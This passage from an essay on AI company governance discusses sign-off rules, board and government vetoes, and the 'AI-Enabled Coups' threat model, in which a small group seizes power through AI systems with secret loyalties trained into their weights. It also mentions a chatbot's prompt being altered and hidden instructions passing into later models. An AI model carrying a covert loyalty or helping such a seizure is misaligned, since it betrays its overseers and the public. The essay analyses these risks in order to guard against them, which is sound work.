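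OpenAI gave one person more formal power. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group made recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, made the final decision, which the board could reverse. A reversal comes too late if the decision was to publish a model's weights or to start using a dangerous model inside the company, so board review is a weaker safeguard than requiring a second person to agree in advance.

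Letting one person stop a release is less worrying than letting one person approve it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security work could keep up. A mistaken pause costs money and delays useful products, but the company can reverse it. A good rule would let one executive impose a pause and require several people to end it.

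### When no accomplices are needed

Safety frameworks mostly address the risk that a developer honestly misjudges a dangerous model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, addresses deliberate misuse. It argues that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power in a country, and that developers and governments should limit any small group's control over such systems.

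Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who wants to take power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Szabo's "required conspiracy" describes the same protection on a smaller scale. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need to persuade them.

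Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or chief executive might openly insist on AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty that later users would not detect. Or a few people at a leading developer might have exclusive use of AI abilities, such as planning or hacking, that nobody else could match.

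The May 2025 change to Grok was a crude version of the second possibility, in which one person altered what a widely used chatbot said about a political subject. People noticed within a day because the replies were so out of place. A loyalty trained into the weights could stay hidden until it mattered, and no reviewer could find it by reading the prompt. Training therefore needs an approval rule like the one for prompts, with at least two people who do not answer to each other checking the data and code that go into a model.

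Among other measures, the paper recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, adding rules against helping with coups to the instructions models follow, and sharing powerful abilities among several independent parties. Some of these measures work like separation of duties. If a legislature, a court and several companies have access to comparable AI systems, none of them can use its own against the others without resistance.

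The strength of this argument depends mainly on how much AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs. Software can already write code and plan a campaign, but it needs robots or people to occupy a parliament. The argument is therefore stronger for a future with many autonomous weapons than for today's models. Secret loyalties are worth guarding against sooner, because developers may use today's models to help train later ones, and a hidden instruction could be passed on.

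Sharing access also conflicts with RAND's advice to let fewer people access the weights. Each new party that can run the strongest models gives thieves another target. The conflict is smaller if developers share the use of a model but keep its weights in one place, and people from several organisations can veto changes to the model. But whoever runs the computers could still block the others from using it, so this arrangement would need a legal or technical guarantee of access.

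### The case against more sign-off

Every approval takes time, and AI developers are competing. Amazon acknowledged that its extra reviews added friction. Anthropic presented its code-review changes as a defence that did not greatly slow its engineers, and relied on Claude to help achieve that. Its scaling policy also takes competition into account. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

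A developer that waits for a careful second opinion while its rivals release similar models may lose money without making anyone safer. This argument is stronger against delaying ordinary releases than against requiring approval for access to model weights. A ten-minute wait for a colleague's approval will not lose the company its lead, but a thief who copies the weights could give that lead to someone else. An emergency override lets staff remove a bad prompt or withdraw an update without waiting for approval.

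Another objection is that sign-off can blur responsibility. Quinn accused Amazon of pushing its engineers to use AI and then blaming them for failing to supervise it. A senior engineer who has to approve 30 changes a day will eventually approve a bad one, and the signature makes it easy to blame that engineer even though someone else set the workload. Professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so a company cannot assume that the person who signed could have caught the problem.

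When there are several approvers, each may also assume that someone else has checked the difficult part, as the nine people who signed Knight's certification documents may have done. OpenAI's explanation of its update mentions tests, user trials and expert testers, but no person responsible for the model's personality. Companies can reduce this problem by giving each approver a separate question. For a new model, one person could certify that outsiders cannot steal it, and another that its behaviour has been tested in long conversations. Anthropic named one officer for its policy, which makes responsibility clearer but concentrates power in that person.

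Outsiders usually cannot tell whether companies carry out these sign-offs. They learned about Amazon's missing approval from anonymous employees, and about xAI's from a short statement that left out how the change got through. Even a genuine record of two signatures does not prove that either person read the request. Anthropic's annual outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

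Anthropic offers some evidence about the decisions themselves. It publishes its risk reports with redactions and shares the full versions with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch errors in the reasoning, but Claude is not an independent reviewer of a report about Claude models.

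Anthropic's policy requires at least one external review when a report covers a model capable enough to automate much of AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion. Because they have 30 days to comment and can't block anything, Anthropic may already be using the model when they find a flaw. The company says it will try to schedule the external review before the reviews by the board and the Trust.

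In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed going further, with a law that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A government veto would be a real second approval because no chief executive could dismiss the approver. It would also give officials power over AI, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a government could misuse, so the veto would have to cover the government's own AI projects too.

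Until then, companies could publish figures that are harder to produce for show than a written policy. The most informative would be the share of bad requests planted as tests that approvers catch, followed by the number of times staff bypassed the controls. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, but did not say how many there had been.
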